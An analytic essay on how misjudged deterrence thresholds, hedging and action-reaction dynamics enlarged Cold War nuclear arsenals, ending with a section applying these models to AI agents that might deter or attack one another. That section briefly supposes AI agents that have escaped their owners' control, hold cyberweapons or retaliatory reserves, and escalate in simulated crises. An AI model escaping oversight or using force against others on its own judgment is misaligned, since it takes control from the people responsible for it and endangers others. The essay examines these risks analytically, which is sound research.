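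A government that sized its force for retaliation would face an easier calculation. At the more favourable rates used earlier, it would need 794 warheads to land 200 in each of two rival countries. A second rival adds targets, and a joint attack might leave it fewer surviving warheads, but it would not automatically need more warheads whenever its rivals built more. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them.

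Lewis proposes that the presidents of all three countries each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two do. All three countries are already below that limit, and satellites can count missiles and bombers well enough to check. China would have the same ceiling as the two larger powers without having to match their warheads, and they would not have to cut theirs. Lewis concedes that the pledge would not stop China from putting more warheads on its existing missiles, and that the three governments would have to decide how to treat China's empty silos. If China loaded every launcher it now has, its total would be about 642.

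## How misjudged thresholds led to larger arsenals, and what else did

A government that doesn't care about parity can still build far more weapons than it needs to deter its rival. It may buy extra weapons because it is unsure of the rival's deterrence threshold, and more whenever the rival builds. It can do both even if its estimate of that threshold is unbiased, although errors about the rival make both more expensive. Several people who helped build the Cold War arsenals instead attributed their size to domestic pressures from factories, budgets and voters.

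### Insurance against guessing too low

Suppose a planner does not know how many weapons he needs to meet the rival's threshold. If he buys one too many, he wastes its price. If he buys too few, he risks a war, and he judges that each missing weapon costs 99 times as much as each surplus one. Let F(x) be the probability that x weapons are enough. One more weapon then wastes 1 unit with probability F(x) and saves 99 units with probability 1 − F(x), so he should keep buying until the two balance:

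**F(x) × 1 = (1 − F(x)) × 99, which gives F(x) = 99 ÷ 100**

He should buy enough to cover 99 percent of the requirements he thinks possible. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many people will want one.

In the table, every planner's best guess is 400 weapons, and he thinks the guess as likely to be too high as too low. Uncertainty by "a factor of two" means that he sees about a two-in-three chance of the true requirement lying between 200 and 800. (The figures assume a bell curve on a scale of ratios.)

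| Uncertainty about the requirement | Force if a shortage costs the same as a surplus | Force if a shortage costs 9 times as much | Force if a shortage costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 400 | 673 | 1,027 |
| Factor of two | 400 | 972 | 2,006 |
| Factor of three | 400 | 1,635 | 5,152 |

A planner in the bottom right-hand corner builds almost thirteen times his best guess. If historians later found that 400 weapons had been enough, they could not conclude that he had overestimated the requirement, because his guess was exactly right and he expected a surplus. Better intelligence would still have saved him most of the money, because the force shrinks quickly as his uncertainty narrows.

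McNamara recommended a rough version of this rule to Kennedy on 5 December 1962. According to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he said that "we ought to buy twice what any reasonable person would say is required". If he was uncertain by a factor of two, doubling would cover 84 percent of the possibilities. That margin would suit someone who thought a missing weapon about five times as bad as a surplus one, so it was fairly modest by the table's standards. But if the requirement he doubled already rested on pessimistic assumptions, as his department's later calculations did, he was allowing for the same dangers twice.

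The newsvendor rule applies when harm grows with each missing weapon. A failure of deterrence is closer to all or nothing, so a planner should keep buying as long as each additional weapon lowers the chance of failure enough to justify its price. With a factor-of-two uncertainty about how many weapons are enough, he should buy more than 2,006 if he would pay the price of about 52,000 to avoid failure. Kaysen, the White House aide, put the cost of 250 Minuteman missiles at about a billion dollars over five years, or $4 million each. At that price, 52,000 weapons would cost about $200 billion, and few officials would have valued America's cities at less. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore justify a very large force even when the planner's best guess of the number needed is small.

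Both versions also assume that a surplus weapon only wastes money. If it also leads the rival to build more, or makes a frightened rival more likely to strike first, the planner has underestimated the harm of a surplus. Correcting the ratio from 99 to 9 would reduce the number in the middle row of the table from 2,006 weapons to 972.

### Building in answer to the rival

A country that wants only to retaliate still has a reason to react to its rival's numbers. If each enemy missile could destroy half a missile on the ground, the country would need half a missile more for every one the enemy added. Let x and y be the two forces, a and b the number each country would want if the other had none, and α the fraction of the other's force that each adds:

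**x = a + αy and y = b + αx**

Suppose each country starts with 400 weapons, the number it would want if the other had none. In every round, each responds to the other's force in the previous round.

| α | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each force settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 | 700 | 750 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 720 | 976 | 1,181 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | no limit |
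| 1.2 | 400 | 880 | 1,456 | 2,147 | no limit |

If both countries have the same base, a, each force settles at a ÷ (1 − α), as long as α is below 1. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the final forces two and a half times as large, even though neither country has become more ambitious.

When one country has a higher base, both build more weapons. Suppose the first country still has a base of 400, but the second has a base of 1,200 because it expects few of its missiles to survive an attack. With α at 0.5, the forces settle near 1,333 and 1,867. The first country has 533 more weapons than it would against a rival with a base of 400. If it does not know why the rival built so many, it may also conclude that the rival is planning to attack.

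Errors in counting the rival's weapons have a similar effect. With α at 0.8 and bases of 400, if one country consistently overestimates the other's weapons by a quarter, the forces settle at 4,000 and 3,600 instead of 2,000 each. If both countries make the mistake, each acts as though α were 1, and the growth never stops. American estimates during the missile gap were wrong by far more than a quarter, but only for a few years.

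The value of α depends partly on what each side builds. A missile with six warheads, each with a 63 percent chance of destroying a different silo, could destroy 3.8 silos on average. If both countries relied on such missiles in silos, α could be far above 1. It would be close to zero for submarines that the enemy cannot find, so two countries that both relied on submarines could ignore much of each other's growth.

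The model leaves out money, bargaining and the possibility that a government changes its mind. It also assumes that each country wants a fixed amount of surviving force, so modeling a government that wanted parity or superiority would require a different equation.

### Richardson's equations

The English mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), who was also a pacifist, had developed a more general model of arms races before the nuclear competition began. In its simplest form, with both countries reacting in the same way, it is:

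**change in x = ky − fx + g**

**change in y = kx − fy + h**

Here k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, and f measures how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make each country arm even if the other had no arms. *Lewis F Richardson*, an introduction to his work from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), calls the two main forces threat and burden.

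When neither force is changing, the first equation becomes x = g/f + (k/f)y. This is the reaction model again, with a base of g/f and α equal to k/f. The forces settle if f is larger than k, meaning that each weapon a country owns slows its buildup more than each weapon its rival owns speeds it up.

Richardson tested the model on military spending before the First World War. The economist Ron Smith, whose review of the evidence PRIO cites, finds some support for such models in Indian and Pakistani spending. But military spending doesn't show how many warheads a country has, and two governments may both raise their budgets because of a third factor.

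Governments also react slowly, since a new missile takes years to develop. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more complicated version of the model. When the delay passes certain critical values, an otherwise stable balance can give way to repeated cycles. The paper interprets these as a chronic arms race in which growing strength leads to exhaustion and détente, and then to new fear. The Cold War had phases that look like this, but the resemblance does not show that delay caused them.

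Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In his model, governments react to levels of arms without asking how much would deter the rival, so they never reach a point where they have enough and can ignore it. McNamara's planners did work out how much was enough, which makes it harder to explain why he came to describe the competition in much the same terms as Richardson.

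### McNamara's "action-reaction phenomenon"

McNamara said in San Francisco in September 1967 that American and Soviet plans influenced each other regardless of what either government intended. Even "realistically potential actions" on one side, he said, would trigger reactions on the other. He also described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons development. Once a weapon worked, he said, people in many places pressed the government to buy far more of it than was prudent.

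McNamara's main example was missile defence. According to University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, which summarises the speech, he argued that a heavy American defence would lead the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He had warned Kosygin at Glassboro that the United States would react the same way to a Soviet defence. This is a good case for the theory because a defence directly raises the number of missiles a rival needs.

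McNamara had accepted similar reasoning about damage limitation. In 1963 his department estimated that more missiles and $80 billion of defences could not keep American deaths below 30 million even if the Soviet Union did not respond to the build-up, and it thought a Soviet response was likely. In a later memorandum to Johnson, he rejected the aim of keeping American losses very low against any force the Soviet Union might build. He thought the programme would be very expensive and probably would not work.

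But in the same speech, McNamara told planners to assume a "worst plausible case". He said that whether Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability was "in a sense" irrelevant, since the United States would keep its ability to retaliate either way. If both governments follow that advice, each reacts to the most dangerous force the other might build, and neither can slow the other's buildup by becoming less hostile. In 1969 George Rathjens, a scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, wrote that the two countries could not curb the arms race without reducing their uncertainty about each other.

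In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the action-reaction theory as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, who supported arms control, later observed that the Soviet Union built up when the United States did and also when the United States slowed down. The numbers of missile launchers fit his remark. According to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert by the end of 1967. It then stopped adding to them. The Soviet Union nearly doubled its intercontinental launchers between 1969 and 1975, passing the American total during that period.

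A defender of the theory could answer that the Soviet Union was reacting late, or that it was reacting to continuing improvements in American warheads and accuracy. Both answers have some truth, but they strengthen Wohlstetter's complaint, because if a reaction can come at any time and in any kind of weapon, no build-up could count as evidence against the theory. Testing the theory would require predicting which Soviet programme each American one would produce, and roughly when.

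### Spirals and reassurance

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis asked instead what each government believes about the other's motives. He contrasted two models. In the spiral model, both governments mainly want security, but each arms out of fear and so frightens the other. In the deterrence model, one government wants to expand and treats any sign of weakness as an opportunity.

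The two models lead to opposite advice. Restraint can calm a frightened rival but may tempt an aggressive one. Building more weapons can stop an aggressor, but if the rival was arming to protect itself, the buildup confirms its fears. A policymaker therefore has to know what the rival wants before choosing between the models, and may not be able to tell from the rival's weapons.

Jervis's spiral also depends on the psychological assumption that each government thinks its own peaceful intentions are obvious, and so cannot believe that the other is arming out of fear. The observer in the Bayes example made the same mistake by underestimating how often a defensive rival would build a large force.

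In work published from 1997 onwards, the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined whether governments that reason correctly could also fall into a spiral. He treated each government as uncertain about the other's motives and about how the other sees it. He found that they could, because a frightened government may build the same weapons as an aggressive one. But he was more optimistic than Jervis about what would follow. Governments that learn rationally tend to form more accurate beliefs about each other over time, and a defensive government can often show that it is defensive by making a concession that an aggressor would be unwilling to make.

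To see when such a signal works, suppose that winning the rival's trust is worth 100 units to a defensive government and 150 to an aggressive one, which could exploit that trust. The defensive government loses 0.2 units for each weapon it gives up, while the aggressive one loses 0.6 because it had plans for the weapon. The defensive government would give up as many as 500 weapons to win trust, but the aggressive one would stop at 250. A cut of between 250 and 500 weapons therefore proves that a government is defensive.

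Now suppose that few of the defensive government's missiles would survive an attack, so it loses 0.5 units for each one it gives up. It would then give up no more than 200, and an aggressor could accept the loss from copying any cut that small. The Soviet Union may have been in this position for much of the Cold War. Its officers expected to launch so few missiles after an attack that a cut large enough to reassure Washington might have looked suicidal to them.

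Kydd later used this argument to explain how Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ended the Cold War. Testimony that Hines collected suggests that one of Gorbachev's concessions was a real sacrifice by Soviet military standards. General Batenin said that by the spring of 1987 the General Staff had everything in place for a rapid conventional offensive in Europe if war came. It was relying on SS-20 missiles to deter NATO from answering with nuclear weapons. That December, Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated those missiles. The United States had to give up its own medium-range missiles in return, but a Soviet government that expected to use the offensive plan would have been unlikely to accept the trade.

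Marshal Akhromeev told Hines that meeting the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988 also made a difference. He said he had been very distrustful of American intentions until then, but found the chiefs thoughtful and responsible. He also said that both sides had misjudged each other's intentions for many years. Talk is easy to fake, so in Kydd's model it should count for little on its own, though these meetings took place after the treaty.

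### The Soviet arms industry

All these models explain Soviet weapons by what Soviet leaders wanted, feared or believed about the United States. But many of the officials Hines interviewed remembered that factories had to keep producing, whatever the Americans did.

After 1965 the Soviet Union had eight to ten ministries for weapons production, each formally equal to the Ministry of Defence. The defence industry department of the party's Central Committee had the largest say in what the armed forces bought. Brezhnev had risen through the defence industry and disliked refusing anyone. In 1976 Dmitri Ustinov, the most powerful figure in the industry, became Minister of Defence. General Gareev of the General Staff recalled that officers felt they "had been taken over by the enemy".

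Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, told Hines that Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a large missile plant, visited Ustinov and asked him to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what the armed forces would do with them, Makarov asked how else he was supposed to feed his workers. Ustinov took the missiles, although the armed forces did not really need them.

Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the Strategic Rocket Forces' institute, later wrote that studies in 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as alert duty required. Kataev said that the navy also had a surplus, holding up to eight standard loads of some submarine missiles when one and a half loads per submarine would have been enough.

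Rival design bureaus added to the waste. General Nikolai Kravets, who worked on missile procurement for thirty years, said the Soviet Union had up to twelve types of intercontinental missile in service at once. Kataev said ten different missiles had once served the same purpose, and he called this an arms race inside the industry. The decision at Yalta in 1969 to produce both the SS-17 and the SS-19 fit the same pattern. Aleksei Kalashnikov of the Strategic Rocket Forces repeatedly proposed cutting the number of types to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he feared unemployment.

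The industry also supplied weapons that military planners thought they didn't need. In the early 1970s Tsygichko and other analysts modelled a nuclear war in Europe. They found that if the two sides used even 2 percent of their available weapons, all operations would stop for two days. The General Staff accepted the results, but the Central Committee rejected them and ordered new short-range nuclear weapons. But not all of the industry's pressure was wasteful. Ustinov pushed for mobile missiles, which would have been much harder to destroy, over Marshal Grechko's resistance.

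From this evidence, Hines concludes that the industry's need for steady work was the main reason Soviet numbers grew. He thinks American misreadings of Soviet intentions did little to drive the arms race, because the Soviet Union would have kept building even if the United States had stopped.

The reaction model shows what would follow if he is right. If the base is 400 weapons for the United States and 1,200 for the Soviet Union, and only the United States reacts, with α at 0.5, the Soviet force stays at 1,200 and the American force settles at 1,000. If the Americans overestimate the Soviet force by half, they build 1,300 weapons, 300 of them unnecessary. The Soviet Union still builds 1,200, so the mistake does not set off a race.

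Soviet forces may not have been quite so unresponsive. Missiles in a warehouse are evidence that the factories produced too many, but they do not account for how many silos the Soviet Union dug or how many warheads it kept ready. Podvig found that planners had set a ceiling on land-based warheads, which suggests that someone could limit the force that mattered most. General Staff officers also had a motive to blame the industry, although Kataev and a former aviation ministry official gave similar accounts. Burr and Savranskaya report that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored Hines's research, was not fully persuaded.

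Hines's own interviews also suggest that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to American forces. Interviewees told him that fear of falling behind had sped up Soviet missile programmes, and they described an effort to overtake the United States. The factories may have wanted orders for their own reasons, but American weapons gave political leaders grounds to approve those orders. Nobody can say how long the leaders would have kept paying if the American force had been a tenth of the size.

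### A thousand Minuteman missiles

Domestic politics also affected American numbers. Bundy wrote in his history of nuclear policy, *Danger and Survival* (1988), that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number "acceptably large". McNamara could not show that it was strategically necessary. Bundy's account, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, adds that the alternatives with real political support were the Air Force's, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles.

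Kaysen noticed in 1963 that the planned number of missiles hardly changed when the argument for it did. The table shows the three successive plans he compared, which the Office of the Historian published with his comments. The missile totals include submarine-launched missiles.

| Plan | Main argument for the force | American missiles planned | Most urgent Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Controlled attacks on Soviet weapons | 1,987 | 1,225 |
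| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 750 |

Over two years the list of urgent targets shrank by 39 percent, while the planned force fell by less than 1 percent. If McNamara had based the size of the force on the targets, it should have fallen much further. Kaysen suspected that the planned force was the smallest McNamara thought the armed services would accept. He predicted that Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief analyst, would respond to his criticism by giving new reasons for the same figures.

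Kaysen decided not to press the point. The cut he favoured would have saved little money in the next budget, and he did not want to give an issue to supporters of Senator Barry Goldwater, who became the Republican presidential candidate in 1964. He also doubted that the Soviet Union would respond much to a difference of a few hundred missiles unless the United States told it about the cut. He was therefore already sceptical of a simple action-reaction theory four years before McNamara's speech.

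Gordon, the budget director, met the same obstacle later that year. He told Johnson that a slower Minuteman programme would face three objections: estimates of Soviet strength were uncertain, McNamara had already cut the Air Force's request substantially and won over the other service chiefs, and Congress and the public would be receiving the first budget without a further strategic build-up. Only the first objection concerned what the United States needed to deter an attack. Gordon thought the country might accept the change if the President strongly supported it.

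This is good evidence that the number 1,000 did not come from any estimate of the Soviet threshold. But McNamara used his assured-destruction calculations to resist larger requests, so the calculations probably helped keep the force well below 2,400. Mistakes about the Soviet Union also influenced what Congress would accept. Its members had heard for several years about a missile gap, and a president who stopped the build-up would have had to persuade them that the danger had been imaginary.

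An official's personal risks may also have led him to buy more missiles as insurance. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of a surplus, and hardly anyone could prove that the extra missiles were unnecessary, but people would blame him if he bought too few and something went wrong. He might therefore act as though a shortage were 99 times as bad as a surplus, even if the true ratio for the country were much lower.

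### What the errors changed

Hines thinks that American misjudgements had little effect on the arms race as a whole, but he accepts that exaggerated views of Soviet aggression "helped to spur" American weapons purchases. He adds that accurate estimates would probably have led to much the same result, because a secretive and hostile government with a large arsenal was reason enough to respond. That is a good argument for some American response, but it doesn't establish which weapons the United States would have built.

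In its budget for 1967, the Defense Department paid for a hedge against a "higher-than-expected" Soviet threat, in case the Soviet Union built a full-scale missile defence and put several warheads on each of its large missiles. The hedge included faster work on the Poseidon submarine missile and the production of Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. The nationwide Soviet defence never appeared, and the treaty of 1972 prohibited one, but the United States had begun deploying multiple warheads by then and kept going. The Soviet Union soon developed its own, and silos on both sides became more vulnerable. This is the clearest case of a hedge against a possible threat producing a reaction.

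Hines found that Soviet engineers often copied American technology even where American actions had little effect on the size of the Soviet arsenal. For example, the Soviet Union built its own space shuttle, Buran, over the objections of the Ministry of Defence, because officials wrongly believed that the American shuttle was a military system.

Overestimates of Soviet missile accuracy had a similar effect on American choices. Podvig notes that some Americans feared Moscow would use the "window of vulnerability" to expand its influence, even if it never attacked. Their remedy included new missiles that could destroy Soviet silos. Those silos really were vulnerable, so Soviet planners had good reason to fear the new missiles.

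American officials also misjudged what it took to deter Soviet leaders. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on targeting what officials thought Soviet leaders valued most: their own power, the structures of the Soviet state and their control of Eastern Europe. Someone leaked the main points so that Moscow would learn of them. This was meant to strengthen deterrence, but Soviet officials told Hines that they saw a plan to kill their leadership in a surprise attack. After hearing how frightened Brezhnev had been during the 1972 exercise, Hines thought the directive might have been unnecessary.

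If so, American officials had overestimated the Soviet threshold. The mistake affected which targets planners chose and how accurate they wanted the weapons to be, but it did not enlarge the American stockpile, which shrank during the 1980s. Changes in targeting and accuracy could alarm a rival more than a larger stockpile would.

Misjudgement might have mattered most in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya note that American officials had come to think Soviet pre-emption unlikely, although the Soviet leadership had not ruled it out. An American president who put forces on alert to show resolve could have convinced Soviet commanders that an attack was coming. This danger depended on how each side would interpret the other's preparations over a few hours or days, so no one could have judged it beforehand from the size of the arsenals.

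After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments took care to avoid another such confrontation, so these beliefs were never tested in one. According to Hines, senior officials such as Brown, Schlesinger and Brzezinski had also ignored the most alarming analysis, though he thought some of their successors in the 1980s were less sceptical.

Hines suggests that one American error made war less likely. Analysts who insisted that any use of nuclear weapons would bring a massive Soviet response were repeating what Moscow wanted Washington to believe. In private, Soviet officials were much less sure that their leaders would order one. A president who believed the analysts had more reason to avoid even a small nuclear strike, so the Soviet Union may have needed fewer weapons to deter the United States than if the analysts had judged its readiness to retaliate accurately.

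## How AI agents could misjudge what deters one another

American and Soviet planners had to guess what would deter the other side, but they were guessing about human beings, who feared death and wanted their cities to survive. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running code, spending money or negotiating with other programs. If AI agents had to deter one another, they might have less evidence for predicting how another agent would respond to a threat, because its developers could have trained it on different data, for a different purpose, and changed it recently.

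AI agents would retaliate by using resources they had held in reserve to impose a loss on an attacker. An agent that runs a firm's computer systems might keep the means to shut an attacker out of services the attacker depends on, and an agent acting for a government might control cyberweapons or drones. Either agent would have to hold these resources back from its main task and keep them usable after an attack. Where courts work, a firm's agent has little need for such reserves, because the firm can sue. Agents of rival states need them more, as do agents that have escaped their owners' control and act for themselves, because no authority can reliably punish their attackers.

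To say that an agent values something means only that its choices tend to protect or promote it. The agent need not have feelings.

### The deterrence condition

An attack does not pay if the loss the attacker expects is at least as large as its gain:

**perceived probability of retaliation × resources destroyed × attacker's value per unit ≥ attacker's gain from attacking**

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 and puts the probability of retaliation at 0.5. A defender that assumes the attacker values each unit of its own resources at 1 will reserve enough to destroy 20 units (0.5 × 20 × 1 = 10). The table shows what happens if the attacker actually values a unit at more or less than 1.

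| Attacker's true value per unit | Deterrence threshold (expected units destroyed) | Reserve needed | Attacker's expected loss if the defender reserves 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 80 | 2.5, so it attacks |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10, just enough |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20, twice what was needed |

A defender that wants to be safe in all three cases reserves 80, eight times what it would need to deter an attacker with a value of 2. The same precaution made Cold War forces so large. If the other agent interprets the surplus as preparation for an attack, it may enlarge its own reserve.

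Errors in different terms multiply together. If the attacker's value per unit could be from 0.25 to 2, and its estimate of the probability of retaliation could be from 0.1 to 0.9, the reserve needed ranges from about 6 to 400.

The condition also assumes that the attacker keeps its gain even if the defender retaliates. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a model of how alliances deter, assumes instead that retaliation cancels the gain. In the example, that would halve the reserve needed at a value of 1, from 20 to 10. The difference is much larger when retaliation is nearly certain. In the model, a four-member alliance that decides by majority has an average 92 percent chance of retaliating, so an attack is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about 11.5 times the harm from retaliation. If the attacker could keep its gain, that threshold would fall to 0.92 times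 the harm. A defender therefore needs to know whether its retaliation would cancel the attacker's gain or only punish the attack.

### Different beliefs about retaliation

An agent's world model is its beliefs about how the world works and what each action will lead to. Two agents with the same values could still disagree about whether the defender's reserve would survive an attack, or whether the defender would use it. If the defender thinks the chance of retaliation is 0.5 and the attacker thinks it is 0.1, the defender reserves 20 when it needs 100 to deter the attacker.

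In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) gives several reasons to expect AI systems and humanity to disagree about who would win a war between them. He argues that nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into its chance of winning, that the conflict might involve methods with no track record, and that the two sides might analyse the same data differently. These reasons apply almost as well to two AI systems of different design.

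Goldstein uses a standard model in which two parties can fight over a prize or divide it. Suppose fighting would destroy 20 percent of the prize. If both think their chances are even, each expects 40 percent from a fight, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than that. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects 52 percent, and no division can give both that much. With that level of destruction, agreement becomes impossible once the two estimates total more than 125 percent.

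Training can make an AI agent overconfident about how an opponent will respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents could fail, warns that an agent trained against opponents that all negotiated in similar ways may be catastrophically overconfident against a new one. High-stakes confrontations would be rare in its training data. An agent may also misread restraint. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), some language models escalated because they predicted that an opponent would not respond aggressively.

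An attacker must also consider agents it has not noticed. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) studies an agent that has found one other agent and must decide whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive as long as possible and cannot be sure that no other agent is watching. In a three-step example where it knows the other agent will attack, it survives an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing.

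That comparison assumes that no hidden agent acts. Dam proves that striking remains the better choice under every belief about hidden agents only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 percent. With two hundred later steps instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9 percent. Above the limit, another choice is better under some beliefs, such as the belief that a hidden agent will punish a strike and protect an agent that holds back.

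An attacker may hold back out of fear of third parties, even if the defender has no reserve. But Dam's limits come from the least favourable hidden agents that the model permits. An attacker with more ordinary beliefs about third parties could still expect to gain from striking when the chance of interference is well above those limits. The defender would have to know the attacker's beliefs to tell how much of its own reserve it could do without.

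### Different ideas of a loss

Nuclear planners could assume that any government would hate to lose its capital. AI agents may have no equivalent.

An agent might run 1,000 copies of itself but need only 50 to finish its task on time. Retaliation that destroys 900 copies leaves it 100, so it loses almost nothing it values. Destroying another 60 leaves 40, and the task fails. The value per unit in the deterrence condition is then an average, which doesn't show that nearly all the loss occurs when the number of copies falls below 50. A defender that planned to destroy 90 percent of the copies, thinking this would be devastating, would stop just short of the damage that matters to the agent.

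An agent might also lose little if it were destroyed while other agents pursued the same goal elsewhere. If its developers had trained it to accept being switched off, it might give no weight to its continued operation. A threat to delete it would then not deter it, though a threat to the firm or government it served might. If that firm or government had specified its wishes badly, the agent's values could differ from those of the human leaders, and a rival that judged the leaders' values correctly could still fail to deter the agent making the decisions.

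Dam's model includes a type of agent that values the damage it expects to do to others and does not care about survival for its own sake. Retaliation could still deter it, but only by ending its chance to do more damage later. If one attack would achieve most of what it wanted, almost no retaliatory reserve would be large enough to deter it.

A defender is mirror-imaging when it fills gaps in its knowledge of a rival by assuming the rival shares its values. An AI agent trained mainly against copies of itself might do this automatically.

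### What behaviour leaves open

An observer cannot infer what another agent values from its behaviour alone without knowing how rational that agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into its preferences and a "planner", the process that turns preferences into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences.

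Suppose an agent has backed down every time a rival threatened it. Three explanations fit this record perfectly: the agent dislikes losses and plans well, it cares about nothing and follows a fixed rule of backing down, or it wants losses and is consistently bad at getting them.

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, the strange explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. This argument is not a full proof, because it depends partly on which programming languages count as reasonable. They conclude that observations are not enough, and that an observer must also make assumptions about what agents want or how they reason.

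This result matters less for deterrence than it first seems, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. A defender who knew that would know which threats worked without needing to understand why. But real defenders see how the agent acts in only some situations, so they need to know something about its preferences to predict what it will do in one they have never seen, such as a chance to disarm a rival completely.

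In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, uses the ultimatum game to show how such a prediction can fail. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

Suppose an observer sees a player reject every offer below 20 percent. The player may dislike unfair offers, or may want a reputation for refusing them so that later offers improve. In Clifton's example, dislike could account for 15 of the 20 points and reputation for 5, or the other way round. The player would make the same choices in both cases, so the observer can't tell which is true from past games, however many there are.

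The observer must now make an offer in a final game, with no reputation at stake. The player will accept anything above 15 percent if dislike is worth 15 points, or anything above 5 percent if it is worth 5. An observer who is 90 percent sure of the lower figure expects to keep about 85.5 percent by offering just over 5 percent and about 85 percent by offering just over 15, so it makes the lower offer. If the true figure is 15, the player rejects the offer and both get nothing.

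An agent that has retaliated against every small attack might have done so to discourage the next one. An all-out attack that destroys most of what the agent has may resemble the final game in a series, with no next attack to discourage. The agent would then retaliate only if it wanted to punish for its own sake or had already bound itself to retaliate. Other agents cannot tell from its responses to small attacks whether either is true.

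*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and conventional trading programs, and found that similar results can hide different ways of bargaining. An agent may also hide its motives deliberately by behaving exactly as a more determined agent would.

### Separately trained agents

An observer that cannot learn another agent's motives from its behaviour has to rely on its prior, the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) points out that game theorists usually assume that players share a prior. Developers who train agents separately have no reason to give them the same prior.

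Clifton gives the example of a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target gives in if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. The threatener commits itself only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it does so because it believes the target puts the chance at 20 percent, when the target actually puts it at 5 percent. The target then refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, leaving both worse off.

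This would not happen if both sides had the same prior. If both used 20 percent, the target would give in, and if both used 5 percent, the threatener would not make the threat. A shared prior prevents the destruction but not the extortion, so a target might not want to agree on a prior that made threats believable.

Training can also give agents incompatible conventions about what is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues trained simple agents on repeated games with more than one reasonable way to cooperate. In one game, the two players earned a payoff only if they chose the same option. The first option gave one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gave each player 2. An agent trained to maximise the total preferred the first option, and an agent trained to favour equality preferred the second. If each chose the option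 it preferred, both got nothing.

Agents trained together usually did well in these games, but their performance fell sharply when the experimenters paired agents trained on different ideas of fairness. In a second game, in which players collected coins on a grid, some agents treated a partner's attempt to follow a different fair rule as cheating and punished it. All the agents had accurate information about each other's rewards, so the conflicts did not come from misjudging each other's values. Real agents would have more ways to disagree than the agents in these small games.

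AI agents that retaliate against attacks need a shared understanding of what counts as one. One developer might train an agent to treat any probe of its network as an attack, while another trains an agent to treat probes as routine. The two agents could then start fighting even though neither set out to attack. They would also need a shared understanding of when to stop. Goldstein notes that human enemies have limited their wars by respecting conspicuous boundaries such as coastlines, and that AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians that could serve as boundaries.

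Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is a side's best choice only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. Without a shared convention, both sides may lack grounds for that much confidence.

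### Where the comparison with states fails

AI agents differ from Cold War governments in ways that could make them either easier or harder to deter.

If two agents are copies of the same model, each could predict the other by asking what it would do itself, so mirror-imaging would often give the right answer. Some decision theorists also argue that an agent facing a close copy should treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice. Suppose an agent gains 10 if it alone attacks, loses 30 if both attack, loses 40 if only the other attacks, and gains or loses nothing if neither does. Attacking leaves the agent 10 better off whatever the other does. But if it treats its choice as evidence and sees a more than 62.5 percent chance that the other will choose the same way, its expected result is better if it holds back.

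Other theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. The prediction may also be wrong, because copies that work for different owners have different instructions and information. Copies also share flaws from training, so if one flaw makes the model misclassify a harmless signal as an attack, every copy may react at once.

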